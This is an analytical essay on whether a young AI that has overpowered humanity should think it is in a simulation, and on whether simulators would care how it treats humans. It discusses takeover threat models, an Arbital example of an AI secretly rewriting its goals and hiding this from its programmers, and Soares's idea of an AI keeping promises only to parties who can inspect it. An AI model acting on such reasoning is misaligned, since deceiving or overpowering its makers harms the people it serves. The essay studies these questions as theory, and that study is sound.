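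The commenter called this importance sampling. Applied to civilizations, it might work as follows. Suppose 90% of histories always end with a peaceful AI, and the other 10% are equally likely to end with a peaceful or a hostile one. If the observer spreads 1,000 runs evenly across all histories, about 100 go to the uncertain ones, and its estimate of how often those end with a hostile AI will usually be within 10 percentage points. Once it can recognize and skip the histories that always end peacefully, it can use all 1,000 runs on the uncertain ones and usually get within about 3 points. It then has to weight the results by how common the uncertain histories are. Half of these runs end with a hostile AI, but uncertain histories are only a tenth of the total, so 5% of all histories end with a hostile AI.

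*Our Reality* applies similar reasoning to whole species. Miller and Turchin expect more simulations of early civilizations, which matter most to the observer's defences. They expect fewer of species wise enough to build only aligned AIs, because aligned superintelligences are a smaller set that a smaller sample will cover. Both claims fit a standard rule in statistics, which gives each group runs in proportion to its importance multiplied by the standard deviation among its members. If early civilizations are four times as important as late ones and equally varied, they get 80% of the runs.

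The claim about wise species is the weaker of the two. What one species wants could be useless or repellent to another, so AIs aligned with their makers may also vary a great deal. An observer that wants to know its rivals' values would then need many simulations of wise species as well.

### What a run would cost

Bostrom estimated that simulating all human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. The product is actually 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about 15 times as many. A planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second could run that history 67,000 to 67 million times a second. The error doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which allows for estimates that are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

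The estimate counts only brains because Bostrom expects the rest of the world to need far less computation. The operator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars, and generate an electron microscope's image only when someone looks at it. If a person notices a flaw, the operator can edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and try again. One sceptic in the discussion of *Our Reality* argued that the complexity of our physics is evidence against any such simulation, since a world built for a particular purpose could have much simpler rules. Others replied that the complexity might exist only where someone examines it.

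An observer interested in AIs has less freedom to cheat, because editing an AI's thoughts may change the behaviour the observer is trying to measure, and an AI that controls a planet's laboratories will be harder to fool than a human. But the observer doesn't have to prevent all suspicion. One participant pointed out that people in real civilizations may also believe, wrongly but reasonably, that they are simulated, and that this may affect the AI they build. A faithful simulation would include such beliefs, and would fail only if its inhabitants found evidence that a real civilization wouldn't have.

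The observer might need even less computation if it simulated only decision-makers in detail. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that perhaps only the thousand or so people working to reduce existential risks would get full minds, while everyone else would be a background character. The participant in the *Our Reality* discussion who would give full minds mainly to the builders of AI guessed that a trillion operations per second, or perhaps a hundred times that, could capture a brain's decisions well enough. Even at Bostrom's highest figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second, simulating 1,000 people for 50 years takes 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations. That is one hundred-millionth of the operations needed to simulate all human history, and a planet-sized computer could run more than 6 trillion such simulations per second.

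The true saving in computation is probably smaller. Bostrom cautions that it isn't clear how much less computation a background character would need, since it still has to behave convincingly around the others. He also notes that simulating computers could eventually take more computation than simulating brains. A thousand brains need at most 10²⁰ operations per second on these figures, while ten million AI chips running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each perform 10²², a hundred times as many. An observer can't leave those chips out if it wants to know what AI they produce. A planet-sized computer could still easily handle the total, at least until the simulated AI starts to build planet-sized computers of its own.

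### Where a run would stop

A simulated superintelligence that performed 10⁴² operations per second would use the full capacity of the observer's planet-sized computer. Each second of its thinking would take as much computation as simulating all of human history at least 67,000 times. Bostrom suggests that if simulating even one technologically mature civilization takes too much computation, we should expect simulators to end a run when its inhabitants are about to reach technological maturity.

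In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin ask their supposed simulator to keep the simulation running, partly because the extra resources needed would be negligible compared with those already used. That may be true of simulating another century of human life, but not of simulating a superintelligence that is turning planets into computers. The simulator could use the same computing power to explore many other branches of the tree.

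*Our Reality* adds that a simulated superintelligence could harm the real universe, so the observer would be safer simulating humans and inferring from them what their AI would do. Superintelligences elsewhere might also see the simulation of a mind like theirs as hostile. Miller and Turchin therefore predict that our simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to an AI or do something that prevents them from ever building one. It might also end if humans guarantee that they will build only one particular type of AI.

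A simulated mind could threaten the superintelligence that runs it, because the superintelligence has to look at the results, and what it learns may influence what it does. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, which advises keeping early AIs from thinking about aliens, gives an example. An AI models a paperclip maximizer and concludes that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

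Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a subtler attack. Suppose an AI's goals refer to whatever causes its sensory input, such as the programmers who type its instructions. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of this AI that, as far as the AI can tell, the most likely source of the typing is the superintelligence itself. The AI might then start to serve it, although no signal has passed between them. The attack works only if the AI can figure out what the distant superintelligence is doing, so an AI becomes more exposed as its models of its rivals improve.

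A mature observer could probably manage much of this risk. In a comment on the first of these entries, Christiano argued that an AI with so much computing power will already be thinking about how to think, and that it needs an accurate sense of its own robustness in any case. The observer can also freeze the simulation at any time and restrict its output. If the only output of each run is which of 1,024 types of AI emerged, the observer receives 10 bits, which leaves little room for manipulation. As for hostility, a distant superintelligence can't see that someone is simulating it and would have to infer this from what it knows about the observer. It may also be running simulations of its own.

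The danger also depends on how far the simulated AI has developed. A young AI has roughly the computing power of the civilization it has just overthrown, while the observer may have the resources of many galaxies. An observer that fears a finished superintelligence has a reason to stop the simulation before the AI becomes one, but that could be some time after humans lose control. The AI may well decide what to do with the humans during that time.

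If a simulation ends at the takeover, the AI never carries out its plans for the humans, so it can ignore this possibility when it makes those plans, unless the observer reads them and responds. Suppose an observer runs 1,000 simulations, ends 990 of them when humans lose control, and lets the other 10 continue. Only those 10 contain an AI that does anything to the humans it has overpowered. This helps Matolcsi's proposal to reward AIs for sparing humans. An AI that is still running after its takeover can't be in any of the 990, so they don't lower the probability that it is in a simulation that offers a reward.

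Matolcsi's simulations can't end that early, because the operators have to see how the AI treats people. But they can stop once the AI has rewritten its own code and the operators' superintelligent advisers have checked that the commitment will last. The crucial period therefore runs from the takeover until shortly before the AI could detect the simulation.

An observer that wants to know an AI's values might need to simulate the period after the takeover. A mature superintelligence might be able to freeze the run at the takeover and read the AI's goals from its program, but those goals may not be settled yet. Training could have left the AI with several conflicting drives, and which one ends up guiding it might depend on what it concludes once nobody can correct it. An observer that can't predict the result would have to let the AI think and act for a while with humans at its mercy. Tallinn's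 superintelligence is looking for partners to talk to, so it would have to go further and run the other superintelligences themselves.

The observer could also copy the AI at the moment of takeover and put the copy through a series of short, invented situations. This would take less computation than continuing to simulate the whole world. But if one of those situations convincingly resembles the aftermath of a takeover, the copy faces the same choice about humans as an AI in a longer simulation, and it can't tell which kind of simulation it is in.

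## How likely a new AI is to be inside such a simulation

If superintelligences run 99 simulated young AIs for every one in base reality, then by Bostrom's bland indifference principle, a young AI should think it 99% likely that it is simulated. Bostrom supports the principle by comparing it to carrying a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effect. If x% of people carry the sequence, someone who has never had a DNA test should think it x% likely that they carry it, even though carriers differ from other people in countless unrelated ways. He adds that if everyone bets on belonging to the larger group, almost everyone wins.

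The analogy depends on there being no test. In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that people with specific evidence about whether they belong to a group should rely on that evidence, not on the group's share of the population. For a young AI, this evidence could be any observation that is more likely in a real world than in a simulated one. The 99% figure therefore holds only if the simulations are good enough to leave the AI without such evidence.

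### Counting when the number of simulations is unknown

The AI also doesn't know that the ratio is 99 to 1. It has to compare theories in which simulations are common with theories in which nobody runs any, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

Their standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Elga holds that Beauty should treat the two tails awakenings as equally likely, because they differ only in her position within one possible world. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) stresses that this doesn't allow her to give all three awakenings equal probability just because they feel the same. Suppose the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time. If Beauty learned that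 it was Monday, she would think tails three times as likely as heads. After tails, Tuesday is as likely as Monday, so the odds of the heads awakening, the Monday tails awakening and the Tuesday tails awakening are 1 to 3 to 3, and the probability of heads is one in seven.

The same answer follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from one's own. Let N be that number, X any other feature of the world, and P the probability before anthropic reasoning. Then

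P_SIA(N = n and X = x) = n × P(N = n and X = x) / E(N),

where E(N), the average value of N, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Beauty, heads gets a weight of ¼ × 1 and tails gets ¾ × 2, which again makes heads one in seven.

The main rival to the self-indication assumption (SIA) is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, observers reason as if they were picked at random from a population called the reference class, and a world is not more likely just because it has more observers. Suppose a young AI thinks it equally likely that there are no simulations and that there are 99 simulated young AIs for each real one. With SIA, the second theory gets 100 times the weight of the first, and the AI is 98% likely to be simulated. With SSA and a reference class of young AIs, both theories stay at 50%, and the AI is 49.5% likely to be simulated.

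SIA has a well-known drawback, the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a billion simulations like its world exist. SIA raises that probability to 99.9%, even though the AI has learned nothing about whether anyone runs simulations.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to avoid this by multiplying the probability that an observer with exactly these memories exists by the probability of picking that observer from the whole population (the reference class). If everything in the world becomes a thousand times more numerous, the first factor grows a thousandfold and the second shrinks a thousandfold, so the product stays the same. If the reference class contains only young AIs, their method also gives 49.5% in the example above. But they recommend a large reference class, which can bring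 back the higher answer. Suppose the class includes the eight billion people of a real Earth, while each simulation contains full minds for only an AI and a thousand people. The 99 simulations then multiply the number of young AIs by 100 but hardly change the total population, so the AI is again about 98% likely to be simulated.

### Where the tree puts an AI

In Tallinn's tree search, the last stages before superintelligence have the most inhabitants. In 2012 the researcher Stuart Armstrong examined whether SIA supports concluding from this that anyone close to superintelligence is simulated. If you knew only that you were in the tree, you should expect to be at the last stage, because most of its inhabitants are. But people already know what stage their civilization has reached, and the open question is whether that stage is the last. Armstrong compared five possible worlds to answer it.

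World 1 is Tallinn's tree, with eight civilizations at our stage. If the number doubles at each of four stages, the five worlds look roughly like this:

| World | Structure | Civilizations at our stage | At all stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tree in which our stage is the last | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | The same tree with one more stage after ours | 8 | 31 |
| 3 | Shaped like world 2, with the total of world 1 | 4 | 15 |
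| 4 | Separate histories, with as many at our stage as world 1 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | Separate histories, with the total of world 1 | about 4 | about 15 |

SIA uses only the third column. If all five worlds start at 20%, worlds 1, 2 and 4 rise to 25% and worlds 3 and 5 fall to 12.5%. World 1 is then no more likely than world 2, where the tree continues past us, or world 4, where the histories are separate and there is no tree. Those separate histories could even be real.

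Favouring world 1 requires a prior that penalizes large populations. If the prior is inversely proportional to the total, world 1 gets about a third of the probability and each of the others about a sixth. Armstrong also pointed out that a superintelligence might skip most of history and simulate only people close to the singularity, the moment when superintelligence arrives. It might even simulate one particular person over and over. SIA favours such worlds so strongly that they dominate unless the prior also gives them a very low probability.

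Another objection applies to the tree itself. If simulated moments multiply all the way to superintelligence, we should find ourselves a fraction of a second before it, not years or decades. This objection is weaker if the observer stops branching earlier. If the tree branches every second, half of its moments fall in the final second. But the observer learns nothing from branching once the outcome is settled, and if the last branching comes five years before the end, about half of the moments fall in those five years. The objection is also weaker for a young AI than for humans, because an AI that has just become able to take over is already close to the time when simulated moments are most concentrated.

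### Miller and Turchin's evidence, as an AI would see it

*Our Reality* lists many features of our world that its thesis would explain. A feature supports the thesis only if it is more likely in an observation simulation than in the alternatives. An AI may not be surprised by the features that a human finds surprising.

Miller and Turchin find it strange that we live so close to what may be the most important event in history. It would be less strange if most conscious beings live shortly before their own simulation's singularity. A young AI can't use this argument in the same way, since every young AI, real or simulated, exists around the time of a takeover. It could still be surprised to find itself young, because a real AI may live for billions of years while a simulated one may be switched off within weeks. Under SIA, however, those later years don't count, since an old AI can tell that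 it isn't young. The timing doesn't distinguish observation simulations from incentive simulations either, because Matolcsi's operators would concentrate on the same period.

*Our Reality* also cites its authors' and readers' unusual interest in superintelligence as evidence that they are simulated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a special position adds much evidence. If there is a 40% chance that simulations of our century are common, and a janitor would then appear in a thousand of them and a president in a million, each should put the chance of being simulated at just under 40% without SIA and above 99% with it. The president's extra simulations make almost no difference in either case.

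The absence of visible aliens is similarly weak evidence that an AI is in such a simulation. Miller and Turchin argue that a civilization is worth simulating only if aliens don't constrain it, and that this explains why nobody has forbidden us to build a paperclip maximizer. But an AI in base reality is also unlikely to take over a planet that powerful aliens supervise. An incentive simulation would probably leave aliens out too, if only to save computation. The absence of aliens may even be evidence against simulations run to study rivals. If an AI starts out thinking that intelligent life is equally likely to be rare or common, and seeing no aliens is certain in the first case and has a 50% chance in the second, it should now think it two-thirds likely that life is rare. If life is rare, a superintelligence has few rivals to study.

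Indifferent simulators would tolerate suffering more readily than humane ones, so suffering is the item on the list most likely to favour observation simulations over Matolcsi's. It doesn't favour them over base reality, where evolution would produce pain anyway. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* adds that if benevolent AIs refuse to run such worlds, simulations become somewhat rarer, perhaps lowering the chance that we are in one from 99.999% to 99.9%. It also suggests that a benevolent AI could switch off people's experiences during intense pain and leave them with false memories of it. One participant in the discussion of *Our Reality*, who lives with chronic pain, was as sure of that suffering as of being conscious. A young AI sees only how people behave, so it has less reason than that participant to rule out a humane operator.

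Miller and Turchin's last main clue is that humanity is racing recklessly toward dangerous AI. They expect an observer to simulate sane species less often. This clue is weaker for an AI that has already taken over, because its makers would probably be reckless in the real world too. Suppose 30% of real species are reckless, and that misaligned AIs take over 90% of reckless species and 10% of careful ones. Then 79% of real takeovers happen to reckless species. If the observer doubles the reckless share to 60%, 93% of simulated takeovers do. Seeing a reckless world therefore favours the simulation by a factor of two for a human, but by a factor of less than 1.2 for the AI. An operator of incentive simulations could also choose reckless species, because it too needs misaligned AIs to test.

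Participants in the discussion proposed another test. If an observer concentrates on histories that could go either way, the people inside should see important events repeatedly depend on chance, as when a bullet narrowly missed killing Donald Trump. An AI with all historical records could look for an excess of such coincidences. But it would need to know how many to expect in an ordinary history, and it has only one history to examine.

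### Which simulations are the most common

In their 2019 classification, Turchin and three co-authors listed reasons for an advanced civilization to run simulations and estimated how many runs each would need. They assumed that the chance of being in a given kind of simulation is proportional to its number of runs.

| Purpose | Estimated runs |
| --- | --- |
| Confining an early AI in a virtual world | Tens to thousands |
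| A confined AI simulating its owners, so that they doubt they are real | Tens to thousands |
| Working out human values for an AI to follow | A few |
| Exploring how AIs originate, and deterring hostile ones | Perhaps trillions |
| Explaining why no aliens are visible | Many |
| Generating training data | Probably not many |
| Resurrecting the dead | Perhaps one |

They also considered entertainment, and simulations built to contain as many observers as possible. They concluded that we are most likely to be in one of those two kinds, in a resurrection, or in a scientific simulation of the first AI's origin or of the missing aliens. They included resurrection, even though it needs few runs, because its operators might deliberately multiply the observers in it.

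This supports Miller and Turchin less than it first appears to, because the entry for the first AI's origin combines two purposes and the figure of trillions belongs to only one of them. Turchin and colleagues get that figure by estimating how many incentive simulations it would take to make every possible hostile AI unsure whether it is real, as in Nelson's proposal. A superintelligence that only wants to know how often AIs turn out hostile may need no more than a thousand observation simulations. If one superintelligence ran that many and another ran a trillion incentive simulations, the incentive simulations would outnumber the others by a billion to one. Observation simulations would be more numerous only if observers vastly outnumbered operators following Nelson's proposal, or if observers needed far more detail than a simple frequency.

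It may also be wrong to count every run equally. The 2019 paper considers the possibility that your chance of being a particular mind is proportional to the energy its computation uses. If a simulated brain uses a millionth of the energy of a real one, a billion simulations would still outweigh one real world by a thousand to one by this measure.

This list of purposes is probably incomplete. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that simulations could also be used for training, as in robotics, where engineers use them to train systems that will later act in the real world. An AI could believe that its whole world is a training simulation, run by an operator who may well have views about how it should behave.

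### Soares and Matolcsi on fooling a particular AI

So far, we have assumed that the simulated AIs are indistinguishable from the real ones. Nate Soares doubts that simulators could make them similar enough to matter.

Matolcsi gives a simplified case. God tells two AIs that they are the only two in existence, one in base reality and one in a simulation run by aliens. They have different goals and have seen different worlds, but neither can tell which one it is. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it receives ten real ones, while the AI in base reality gets nothing for giving one up. Matolcsi expects both to give up the planet. The aliens don't need to copy the real AI for this to work.

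Soares replied that the argument relies on God's announcement. Without it, an AI has to work out how likely it in particular is to exist in physical reality and in a simulation. Let p be the probability that it exists in an ordinary branch of the physical universe descending from the Big Bang. The simulators don't know which AIs exist in such branches, so they have to sample from a distribution of possible AIs. If that distribution has an entropy of N bits, sampling from it is about as unpredictable as picking one of 2^N equally likely options. The probability of being in the simulation is then roughly p × 2^−N. With N = 30, the simulators would need about a billion runs to simulate one particular AI, and with N = 100 about 10³⁰. Soares doesn't think humanity could give so many AIs ten planets each.

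Matolcsi answered that the AI doesn't know which AIs arise in base reality either, so it should apply the factor of 2^−N both to being simulated and to being real, and the factor cancels. Suppose that out of 100 civilizations, 50 align their AI and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover, while the other 50 have real takeovers. There are then 100 simulated takeovers and 50 real ones, so an AI that knows only this should think it two-thirds likely that it is simulated. If it then learns that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, the probability stays at two-thirds, because each detail is equally surprising whether or not the AI is simulated.

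The chance that a new AI is simulated depends on how closely the simulators' distribution of AIs matches nature's, and on whether the AI can spot a mismatch. Take the same 100 civilizations and suppose nature produces 1,000 equally common kinds of AI. If the simulators sample the same 1,000 kinds, each kind has twice as many simulated members as real ones, so the chance is two-thirds however many kinds there are. Now suppose the simulators spread their runs over a million kinds that include the natural 1,000. An AI that knows it is one of the natural kinds should put its chance of being simulated at only 0.2%, but one that can't tell which kinds are natural should still put it at two-thirds.

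Soares thinks the mismatch would be enormous, and compares it to gas that starts in one corner of a box and spreads out. Vastly more arrangements of the spread-out gas seem plausible than the laws of physics allow from that starting point. Beginning the simulation ten minutes earlier barely helps, and to match nature, the simulators would have to start from something like the Big Bang. Matolcsi's fallback was to watch real planets instead. Soares thought a simpler plan would achieve the same thing, with surviving humans offering a star to any AI they meet that has kept a copy of its makers. He expects such sales to matter more than simulation schemes, but doubts they would reliably turn out well, since other aliens might buy humans for reasons of their own.

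Soares's entropy argument also requires the AI to act as if it knew that its world was real rather than simulated. He argued that an AI should accept the simplest explanation of what it sees, which is an orderly history since the Big Bang, even though it can't run the calculation that would confirm it. He called this a wobbly step, and said that humanity lacks a theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should form beliefs. Matolcsi saw no reason why a young AI would know the distribution of real worlds better than superintelligences with the resources of many galaxies. His argument seems stronger on this point, at least for an AI in its first weeks. The two did not agree, and discussed a $100 bet on whose side a panel of judges would take.

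The objection may be even weaker against observers, since they are trying to make their simulations match nature. They can compare their simulations with the rivals they eventually meet and correct the distribution. But an observer creates a new mismatch if it deliberately runs uncertain histories more often than they occur in nature.

### Does the argument undermine its own premises?

A new AI learns about computers, brains and the size of the universe from the world around it. If that world is simulated, the AI may have no reason to believe that anyone outside has enough computing power to run the simulation.

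Turchin and his co-authors answer this circularity objection with a story in which an apparently all-knowing alien tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is right, and if it isn't, you are dreaming it, so you are dreaming either way. The philosopher David Chalmers argues similarly that if our evidence about computers is accurate, we are probably simulated, and if it is badly misleading, a simulation is the most likely reason. Carlsmith doesn't accept the second claim. Evidence can mislead in many ways, and a sceptic can conclude that simulations are harder to run than they look.

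This problem is smaller for observation simulations than for most other kinds. An observer that wants to predict the rivals in its own universe has to give its simulated species roughly the same physics. The AI inside would then have mostly accurate beliefs about the outside universe, except about its own place in it. A simulation made for entertainment wouldn't need to have similar physics.

Carlsmith also identifies a gap in the usual argument. Suppose a young paperclip maximizer on Earth plans to run 1,000 simulations of alien species building AI. It can't be in any of those, because none of them contains Earth. In Carlsmith's version, humans plan to simulate only squid-like people. Expecting these simulations to be run therefore doesn't give the AI or the humans a reason to doubt that they are outside a simulation.

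He thinks a better argument starts from what one should have believed before seeing any evidence. Suppose one species' AI simulates 1,000 other species, whose AIs wrongly expect to run simulations of their own. Nothing about humans suggests that their AI is the one running the simulations. If humans are equally likely to be any of the 1,001 species, an AI on Earth has one chance in 1,001 of being the simulator. Even if humans were ten times as likely as any one of the others to be the species that isn't simulated, the odds would still be 100 to 1 that the AI is simulated.

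This only rules out being confident that many such simulations exist and that one is outside them all. It doesn't settle how likely the simulations are. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. A numerical example shows where Thomas and Carlsmith disagree. Suppose an AI starts out sure that it is real, with a 1% chance that its universe will contain a million simulations of worlds like its own and a 99% chance that it will contain none. It then accepts that it could be in any of those simulations. If it keeps the odds of the two theories at 1 to 99 on the assumption that it is real, each simulated position gets as much weight as the real position in the universe with simulations, and the AI becomes 99.99% sure that it is simulated. Carlsmith sees no reason to keep those odds fixed. The AI could instead divide the original 1%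 among all the positions in the universe with simulations, which leaves it 99% sure that it is real.

Carlsmith leans toward SIA but worries about where this kind of reasoning leads. An AI might have excellent evidence that simulations are impossible, yet the possibility of a vast civilization simulating countless worlds where simulations seem impossible could outweigh that evidence. He compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins an argument by naming a large enough number.

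The AI's own simulations could also be evidence about whether it is in one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thomas's paper notes that most simulations probably don't contain further simulations. Finding that billions are running in one's own world could therefore make it less likely that one is simulated. A mature AI that fills a galaxy with simulated civilizations would have good reason to think its world is real. A young AI doesn't have this evidence when it decides what to do with the humans, because it hasn't built any simulations yet.

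## Whether an observer cares how the simulated AI treats humans

An observer that runs its simulation past the takeover will see what the AI does with the humans, but it may not care what happens to them. A paperclip maximizer has no wish for the simulated humans to survive. It may still want to know whether the AI killed them, just as a bank that doesn't care about an applicant's former landlord may want to know whether the applicant paid the rent.

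The operators Matolcsi describes want more AIs to spare humans. An observer that treats the humans' fate as evidence wants only an accurate record. It is equally satisfied if the AI kills everyone, provided the observer learns something.

### What killing or sparing would reveal

An observer preparing to meet rivals would want to know their final goals, how patient they are, how they handle risk, whether they keep bargains, and how they treat anyone weaker. How an AI treats its makers gives some evidence about all of these, but the evidence is often weak.

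An observer learns little about an AI's goals from seeing it kill humans, because AIs with very different goals would do so. An AI that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to build telescopes can both use the Earth as raw material, and the observer would learn more from what they build afterwards. Sparing humans is more informative if it is rare, but an AI might do it for several reasons. Suppose one AI in ten cares somewhat about its makers and always spares them, while a tenth of the others spare them for a selfish reason, such as the hope of selling them to aliens. Out of 100 AIs, 10 then spare their makers because they care and 9 for selfish reasons. An observer that sees an AI spare its makers can be only 53% sure that the AI cares about them.

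Sparing humans is also some evidence that an AI is patient. Suppose that leaving the Earth alone delays an AI's expansion by a year. If the AI values each year's paperclips 10% less than the previous year's, it loses a tenth of the value it expected. If it counts all paperclips equally and expects to make them at a steady rate for 10 billion years, it loses one part in 10 billion. But a patient AI may only be postponing the decision. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* points out that an AI can always kill humans later but can't undo it, which is a reason to wait. An observer that ends the simulation after a few years can't tell whether the AI was being merciful or only waiting.

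An AI's treatment of humans is harder to interpret as evidence about its attitude to risk. A cautious AI might kill humans so that they can't switch it off or build a competitor, and another cautious AI might keep them in case they turn out to be useful. Turchin thinks the first kind of caution is mistaken, because while humans can still hurt a young AI, it needs them to run its power stations, and once it no longer needs them, they can't hurt it. It could also stop them from building a competitor without killing them. Even if Turchin is right, the observer would need to know what the AI believed before inferring anything about the AI's attitude to risk.

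How an AI treated its makers directly tests whether it keeps bargains only if it promised them something. Suppose humans release an AI in return for a promise to leave them the Earth, and it breaks that promise. Soares has argued that this wouldn't mean it would cheat other superintelligences. On his account, such an AI keeps a bargain when the other side's decision actually depends on whether it will. Humans who can't read the AI's mind have to guess, and they would release a traitor that looked trustworthy just as readily as an honest AI, so the AI gains nothing by being honest with them. Soares also imagines an AI that adds an obscure component to its own mind, which a superintelligence would spot and humans would miss. It could then keep its promises to anyone able to find the component and betray everyone else. If he is right, an observer that can read its rivals' minds shouldn't worry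 much about how they treated humans who couldn't.

How the simulated AI treats humans is the most direct evidence of how it treats the weak, which could matter to an observer that expects to be weaker than some of the rivals it meets. But even a weak superintelligence is in a very different position from a defeated humanity, because it may hold several galaxies and be able to wreck them before it loses them. A rival that crushed its makers because they had nothing to offer might therefore still negotiate with the observer, while one that left its makers alone because they were harmless might attack a neighbour it considers dangerous.

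### When sparing costs almost nothing

How much the observer learns also depends on how much the AI gives up for humans. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. *Message to Any Future AI* calculates that an AI with a galaxy could give humans the energy of 100,000 stars with a millionth of its resources.

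Suppose that half of all young AIs care a little about their makers and half are indifferent. When sparing their makers means giving up almost nothing, 99% of the caring AIs do it, and so do 80% of the indifferent ones, because any slight reason is enough. If the observer sees an AI spare its makers, the chance that the AI cares rises only from 50% to 55%, but if it kills them, the chance falls to 5%. Now suppose that sparing them means giving up a lot, and that 40% of the caring AIs and 1% of the indifferent ones do it. Sparing them then raises the chance to 98%, while killing them lowers it only to 38%.

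How much an AI sacrifices by sparing humans changes over time. At first it may need them, so keeping them alive benefits it. Later, when it has its own factories but hasn't yet left the planet, Earth is its most accessible source of material, and sparing humans requires the greatest sacrifice. Once it controls other stars, the sacrifice becomes trivial. An observer interested in mercy would therefore watch the middle period most closely. It could also run copies of the same AI with different sacrifices required, to find how much the AI will give up before it abandons the humans. The observer would learn far more from this than from seeing only whether the AI spared humans in one case.

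### The case for indifference

Even if sparing humans is good evidence of something, the observer may not reward an AI for it. Soares made this objection to an imagined opponent, who suggested that a paperclip maximizer might be nice to humans in case its simulators reward niceness. He saw no particular reason to expect this, since they could just as well reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. He thought people imagine simulators who want AIs to be nice because they want the story to end well. Some simulators may care about humans, but he doubted they would offer enough to matter, because there are so many other things to care about.

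A critic raised a similar objection in an online discussion of whether the simulation hypothesis might make AIs safe by default. The critic listed other things the simulators might be testing, such as how well the AI designs a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) or how faithfully it pursues its own goals. An AI that knows nothing about the world outside can't assume that its simulators care about humans. The critic concluded that the argument works only if simulations that reward courses of action in which humans survive are, in total, more probable than those that reward courses of action in which humans die.

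The person defending the argument answered that hardly anyone would simulate an AI for the purpose of seeing it kill its makers. In most tests the deaths would be a side effect, and an easily avoidable one. This is a fair reply to part of the objection. An AI in a Dyson sphere test could leave the gap for the Earth and lose about a two-billionth of its score, so such a test is hardly a reason to kill anyone. But it isn't a reason to spare anyone either, and a long list of unrelated tests doesn't add up to a simulator that pays for kindness. (A simulator that did pay for cruelty would be a different problem.)

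An observer that studies rivals wants to predict how other superintelligences will behave toward it, and what they did to their makers is only indirect evidence of that. It could learn more directly by examining the AI's design, or by letting the AI develop and then simulating its encounter with a neighbour that has a large fleet. These methods take a lot of resources or are dangerous, so the indirect evidence may still be worth collecting, though an observer with good access to the AI's mind would have little use for it.

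### A letter to the observer

Miller and Turchin try to show that even a paperclip maximizer has selfish reasons to care about humans. Their letter to the maximizer, published in July 2025, asks it not to turn off our simulation and to make people smarter. They accept that it will never value anything except paperclips, so they argue only that humans could be useful to it. For example, people might notice blind spots in its thinking. Researchers once found that a Go program much stronger than any human would blunder when they added one or two meaningless stones to the board.

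Three of their other arguments concern how the paperclip maximizer treats the people in its power. The maximizer might itself be in a simulation, and whoever runs it might judge the maximizer by how it treats the conscious beings inside its own computers. It might also meet aliens who built a superintelligence that protects them. Miller and Turchin expect such a superintelligence to consider the maximizer's past treatment of biological civilizations when deciding whether to cooperate. The last argument is about acausal trade. Humans in another universe may have avoided building a paperclip maximizer, and they might make some paperclips there if they predicted that this one would treat its simulated humans well.

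These arguments are all about how the observer should treat simulated humans. They don't imply that it should care how a simulated AI treats them, though the two questions are easy to confuse. An observer could reward an AI for sparing its makers and then switch off the simulation with everyone in it. It could also let an AI kill everybody, record the result, and restore the victims from a saved copy to live out their lives somewhere pleasant.

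An observer that doesn't value humans can still have a reason to care how other AIs treat them. If it accepts that aligned superintelligences will hold a bad record against it, it should expect them to hold bad records against its rivals too. An AI that killed its makers may find it harder to form alliances than one that spared them, so an observer trying to predict alliances has a reason to find out which AIs did what. For this purpose, the observer only has to keep a record. Whether an AI should spare humans to protect its own reputation is a separate question.

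The argument about reputation requires somebody to find out how the observer treated simulated humans. The simulations run on the observer's computers, and it could delete or forge the records before it meets anyone. An alien superintelligence might still find out by examining the observer's mind or predicting what it would have done, but it would then probably also learn how the observer treated its real makers. A misaligned superintelligence may well have killed them, and kindness to simulated humans might not make up for that.

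The argument about trade depends on how many resources the distant humans would have to give up to make paperclips. Soares expects friendly powers to do most of their good in universes they already control, where it takes fewer resources. They might still trade for something the observer can provide with few resources, which could include letting a few simulations continue.

One reader asked whether a superintelligence clever enough to simulate aliens could fail to think of the letter's arguments on its own. The authors' side replied that it could, because it is running trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignoring almost all of the details. That may be a reason to write the letter, but it also suggests that the observer could overlook the humans' fate entirely, especially if it only needs to learn from each simulation what type of AI emerged.

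### Operators who test for kindness

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post from April 2025, describes operators who judge a powerful agent almost entirely by how it treats weaker beings. They put the agent in a world where it seems to have no equal. If it spares a few resources for the weaker beings there, the operators reveal themselves and let it have more resources in their own world. If it treats them harshly, the operators are less generous, but they don't punish it severely, because they might be in a karma test themselves.

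In the post's main example, the agents are a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry and rule a fantasy world. Some of their subjects warn them that the world may be a test, but the warnings sound just like the pleas of desperate victims. If the wizards torture someone, the operators replace the victim with an actor. After a few years they take the wizards out of the simulation, explain that magic doesn't exist, and settle accounts.

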